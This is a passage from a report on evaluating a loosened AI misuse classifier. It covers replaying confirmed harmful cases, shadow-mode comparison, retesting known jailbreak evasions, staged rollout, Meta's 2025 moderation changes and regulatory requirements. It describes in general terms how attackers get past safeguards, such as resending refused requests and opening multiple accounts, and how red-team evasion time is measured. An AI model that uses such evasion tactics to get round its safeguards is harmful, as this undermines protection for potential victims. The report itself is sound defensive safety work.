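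The limit should apply to the worst loss the evidence allows. If tests suggest the change would lose three catches but can't rule out 20, it isn't ready. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar approach. It compares the effectiveness of safeguards with the measured risk and adds safety margins according to the uncertainty.

### Replaying confirmed cases

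The test that takes the least work is to run the new classifier on old conversations that reviewers have already confirmed as harmful, because nobody has to read anything new. Suppose the company has 200 of these from earlier months, and the new classifier flags 194. It misses 3% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. Out of 90 monthly catches, it would miss about three and probably no more than six.

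The test covers only harmful conversations that the old classifier flagged and a reviewer recognised, so it leaves out any that reviewers wrongly dismissed. The wording of the attacks may also be months out of date. If engineers trained the new classifier on the 200 test conversations, the result won't show how well it catches harmful conversations that were not in its training data. A company that deletes its traffic after 30 days will have few cases to replay unless it keeps the confirmed ones separately.

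Engineers should also replay ordinary traffic to check that flags fall by 85%. That traffic should include an unusual week, such as one when a disease outbreak was in the news.

### Conversations that only the old classifier flags

Next, the operator runs both classifiers on live traffic. The old one still decides what happens, and the new one runs in shadow mode.

| | New classifier flags | New classifier doesn't flag |
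|---|---|---|
| Old classifier flags | 1,513 | 8,576 |
| Old classifier doesn't flag | 0 | 989,911 |

The change makes no difference to the 1,513 conversations that both classifiers flag or the 989,911 that neither does. Any newly missed harmful conversations are among the 8,576 that only the old classifier flags, so reviewers should read a sample of those. If they instead read 600 random conversations from everything the new classifier leaves unflagged, only about five would come from that group. In practice, a retrained classifier will also flag some conversations that the old one didn't, and any harmful ones among them offset the losses.

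Suppose readers check a random 600 of the 8,576 released conversations and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the released conversations could still be harmful, which is about 43, or nearly half of the 90 that the old classifier caught. Even with this result, the change could save $43,000 a month while letting through $215,000 of losses. To rule out nine or more harmful conversations by random sampling alone, readers would have to check about 2,430 conversations and find no harm, which takes about 200 hours.

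They can find real problems that are now missed faster by reading the most suspicious conversations first. Suppose 300 of the released conversations were among the old classifier's 1,000 highest-scoring flags. A random sample of 600 released conversations would include only about 21 of those, but readers could read all 300 in 25 hours. A language model can search the remaining 8,276 for others worth reading.

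Targeted reading doesn't put an upper limit on the lost catches elsewhere, so the operator still needs some random sampling. If the 300 targeted conversations include two harmful ones, the operator can tolerate six more. Readers would then have to find no harm in a random sample of 2,880 from the other 8,276 conversations. Reading all 3,180 would take 265 hours and cost about $16,000, less than 40% of the first month's saving.

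While the old classifier is in force, reviewers already see the conversations that only it flags as ordinary flags, but their dismissals can't settle whether the new classifier is missing real harm. As in an audit of dismissals, a second reader should judge a sample of these conversations blind, mixed with some that both classifiers flagged.

Any pattern among the newly missed cases matters as well as their number. Three unrelated misses are probably bad luck, but if all three were phrased as health questions, the new rules have created an exemption that attackers can learn to use, and the number of misses will grow.

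### Retesting known evasions

The operator should also rerun every evasion that has worked before. Suppose the company keeps a private file of 40 techniques and tries each with three new requests, making 120 attempts. The old classifier stops 112 and the new one stops 110. That difference of two could mean that the new classifier lets through seven attempts that the old one stopped, and stops five that the old one let through. Engineers should look at each of the seven, because they are new openings for attackers.

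The requests have to be new because a company may train its classifiers on the originals. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that collects jailbreaks from the internet, a bounty programme and black markets, and uses them to update its classifiers every 24 hours.

Their main proposal is to measure how much a safeguard slows an attacker down. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the damage from each success and the average chance of success, which depends on how long attackers persist. The estimate is based on the assumption that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, but get answers more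 slowly.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and could get two a day from an unguarded model, finishing in 30 days. Evading the old classifier adds 90 days and evading the new one adds 20, for totals of 120 and 50 days. If 5% of attackers would persist for 120 days and 20% for 50 days, the new classifier lets four times as many finish. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the shares of attackers who persist would be guesses. Even so, a drop in evasion time from 90 days to 20 is a clear warning, and counting flags would not reveal it.

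A company can report these tests without teaching anyone the techniques. It could publish how many it tried, how many each version stopped, how many results changed in each direction and who checked them. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let an auditor confirm later that the company had used the same file. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how the software industry's practice of disclosing vulnerabilities could be adapted to AI safeguards.

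### Releasing in stages and going back

Once the new classifier passes these tests, the operator can apply it to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. The 1% stage can reveal software faults. The new classifier should raise about 15 flags in a month at 1%, and if it raises none, it almost certainly isn't running. That month covers 10,000 conversations, of which about one is harmful, so this stage can't measure how many harmful conversations the new classifier misses that the old one would have caught.

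The operator should assign whole accounts to either the old or the new classifier. If it assigned single conversations at random, a user could resend a refused request until it reached the looser classifier. Attackers can get around this by opening more accounts. If 10% of accounts have the new classifier, someone with ten accounts has a 65% chance of holding at least one with the new classifier. For severe harms, starting with customers whose identity the operator has verified is safer.

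The old classifier should keep running silently at every stage, so that staff can still list the released conversations and read the riskiest each month. Anthropic lost this ability on its contractor platforms, where logging stopped when blocking did. If the old classifier used to block conversations, staff can also see how the released ones end.

The conditions for reversing the change should be numerical thresholds, and a single engineer on duty should be able to act on them without a meeting. How quickly the developer must respond depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that gives itself a month to correct a dangerous deployment. In their simulation, a month was enough because risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. They say the month is arbitrary. It suits attacks that need weeks of help from the AI, but an agent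 that can copy a customer database in 20 minutes would need an automatic response.

Restoring the old classifier also restores its workload. If the company has moved its reviewers to other jobs, nobody will be there to read the 10,089 flags a month, so it should keep the staff available until the review date. On that date somebody has to decide whether to switch off the old classifier or restore it. They should still expect most of the new one's flags to be false. If it keeps 87 of the 90 catches, 94% of its 1,513 flags will be false alarms.

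### Meta's looser enforcement in 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its automated moderation in January 2025 and has published results since. It restricted automatic removal to serious violations, such as posts that promote illegal activity, and said it would act on milder ones only when users reported them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta would also require its systems to reach a much higher confidence level before removing anything. Truth on the Market (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling this a trade-off that would mean catching fewer violations.

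Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* gives a baseline error rate for December 2024, when the company removed millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, not counting large spam attacks. Meta then audited its automated systems and switched off the ones that made too many mistakes while it improved them. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

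Meta also reports prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material, which it estimates by labeling samples of content. Prevalence changed little in most categories, and the clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Mistakes | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | Baseline |
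| Q1 2025 | Half as many in the US | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Over 75% fewer in the US | Rose, no figure given | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Worldwide, under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which changed the labels |
| Q4 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
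| Q2 2026 | Worldwide, about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The fall in mistakes is less impressive than it looks, because removing fewer posts reduces mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. At a 15% error rate, a company makes 150 mistakes if it removes 1,000 posts and 75 if it removes 500. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Social Media Today called Meta's summary misleading for this reason and argued that reduced enforcement means more harm.

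Accuracy improved somewhat. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. But if the number of US removals had stayed the same, a 75% cut in mistakes would have left only 2.5% to 5% of those removals wrong. Either accuracy improved much more in the United States than elsewhere, or a large part of the cut came from removing less content.

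The prevalence figures are hard to compare over time. By mid-2026 the figure for violent content on Facebook was about three times the 2024 baseline, but Meta had changed its reviewers' training in between. Better training had raised measured prevalence once before, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* acknowledges. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase was real. Meta could have shown them by having the retrained reviewers relabel a stored sample from 2024. The comparison may get harder, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence.

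The looser enforcement caused some of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributes that quarter's rise in violent content to the changes, and says the company responded with measures such as better enforcement guidance. Meta credits the fall of about a fifth in late 2025 to adjusting its automatic detection, which also suggests that the detection settings matter.

When Meta changed its thresholds, it also ended its US fact-checking programme and changed how its algorithms treat certain topics, which makes the effect of the thresholds harder to isolate. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, thought the algorithm changes were the least clear and probably the most important. Applying the new thresholds to a random group of accounts first would have separated their effect from that of the other changes.

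Meta also loosened some rules. The digital-rights group EFF objected that it did so selectively, in particular by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. A post that the new rules allow counts as neither a mistake nor a violation, so the prevalence of violations can stay flat while users see more of what the old rules prohibited. An operator who redefines a classifier's target should therefore label the released cases under both the old and the new definition.

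The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) complained that Meta hadn't given examples of content that it used to remove and would now leave up. Without them, readers couldn't tell whether the platforms would change dramatically or hardly at all. An AI company could publish examples of harmless requests that it used to flag and no longer does, such as a question about a blood test, without helping attackers.

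Despite these faults, Meta published a baseline, reported what got through as well as what it removed, and admitted that it had caused one increase itself. Most of Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5's safeguards gave figures only for the drop in blocking.

### Who should approve a change

Sales staff hear from the customers whom a classifier blocks, but the victims of a missed attack are often not customers, so false positives affect the company more directly than misses do. The people who run the classifier have the opposite bias, because others will blame them for one serious miss but rarely for 10,000 false flags. They may also be reluctant to give up a tool they spent years building.

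Someone who has no sales target and doesn't maintain the classifier should decide whether to approve the change, and each side should put its objections in writing. Both sides should agree on the acceptable loss before testing, while neither knows the result.

Some further rules make the evidence harder to skew. Clymer and colleagues would pay testers well for getting past the safeguards but give them no equity in the company, since equity might discourage them from finding problems. Engineers should also use the final set of test cases only once. If they instead try 20 unsafe versions on it, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

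A change can be right even if the motive for it is bad. According to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*, Zuckerberg feared retribution from Donald Trump and was also frustrated by his systems' high error rates. The error rates were high regardless of why he acted on them. A limit set in advance lets outsiders judge the result without guessing at motives.

An outside body can also advise a company before it extends a change more widely. Meta first tested Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, in the United States. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has since agreed to advise on extending them worldwide.

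### What the rules require

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then justify the whole arrangement. AISI also sees value in showing that justification to third parties and publishing a redacted version. When a company loosens a classifier, its earlier evidence that the safeguards work no longer describes the system in use. Loosening a classifier can also undermine Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which claims that the developer will keep or improve the safeguards for as long as the model is available.

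The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it, for example because safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". If they update the framework, they log how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's full risk process also applies again before a significant update to an existing model.

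A new threshold might not change the framework's text, in which case the log and the five-day notice wouldn't apply. Whether the company has to reassess the framework depends on how much detection it has lost. It can't tell that from the fall in flags, so it needs the side-by-side comparison to find out whether it must reassess. The Code encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and it doesn't treat every loosening as a step backwards.

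Signatories to the Code also base decisions to release a model on whether the risk is acceptable, and assign responsibility for owning, overseeing and checking risks (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). If a loosened classifier lets through something that causes a serious incident, the first report to the authorities is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

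Company frameworks leave more to the company's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a deployment reduce the risk of severe harm enough. The group also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. This implies that a rival's carelessness could be a reason for OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company would deploy a model that contributes substantially to a threat once it has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. A retrained classifier needs its own validation, since the tests of the old one don't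 carry over.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to covering both false alarms and misses. It recommends publishing false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside how easily people can bypass the safeguards, with separate figures for each major way a company offers the model. It also recommends extra oversight of vetted researchers if a company relaxes its restrictions on them. When a company changes a classifier, the most useful disclosure would be the fall in flags together with results from before and after the change on the same harmful requests.

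### A change record

The record below fits on one page and uses the figures from the running example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | A retrained classifier replaces the old one for all users |
| Reason | 99.1% of the 10,089 monthly flags are false, and most of those concern health questions |
| Expected gain | 8,576 fewer flags a month, saving about $43,000 |
| Acceptable loss | No more than 8 of the 90 monthly catches |
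| Confirmed harmful cases | The new classifier flags 194 of 200, so it should lose about 3 of 90 catches |
| Released conversations | Staff read all 300 with high old scores and found 2 harmful. They read a random 2,880 of the other 8,276 and found none. The total loss is at most 8, with 95% confidence |
| Known evasions | The old classifier stops 112 of 120 and the new one 110. A separate rule now blocks the 7 new openings |
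| Stages | 1% of accounts for a month, 10% for a month, then everyone |
| Logging | The old classifier records its verdicts throughout. Each month staff read the 300 riskiest released conversations and a random 100 |
| Conditions for going back | Staff confirm more than 8 lost catches in a month, the new classifier misses more than 15 of 100 planted cases, or its flags fall below half the expected number |
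| Who can go back | The engineer on duty, alone |
| Proposed by | The product team |
| Approved by | The head of risk, who has no sales target and doesn't maintain the classifier |
| Objection | The classifier's owner wanted a limit of 4 lost catches |
| Disclosure | The company publishes the fall in flags and both classifiers' results on the 200 cases and 120 evasions, without the texts |
| Review date | May 3, 2027, or the next model release if that comes sooner |
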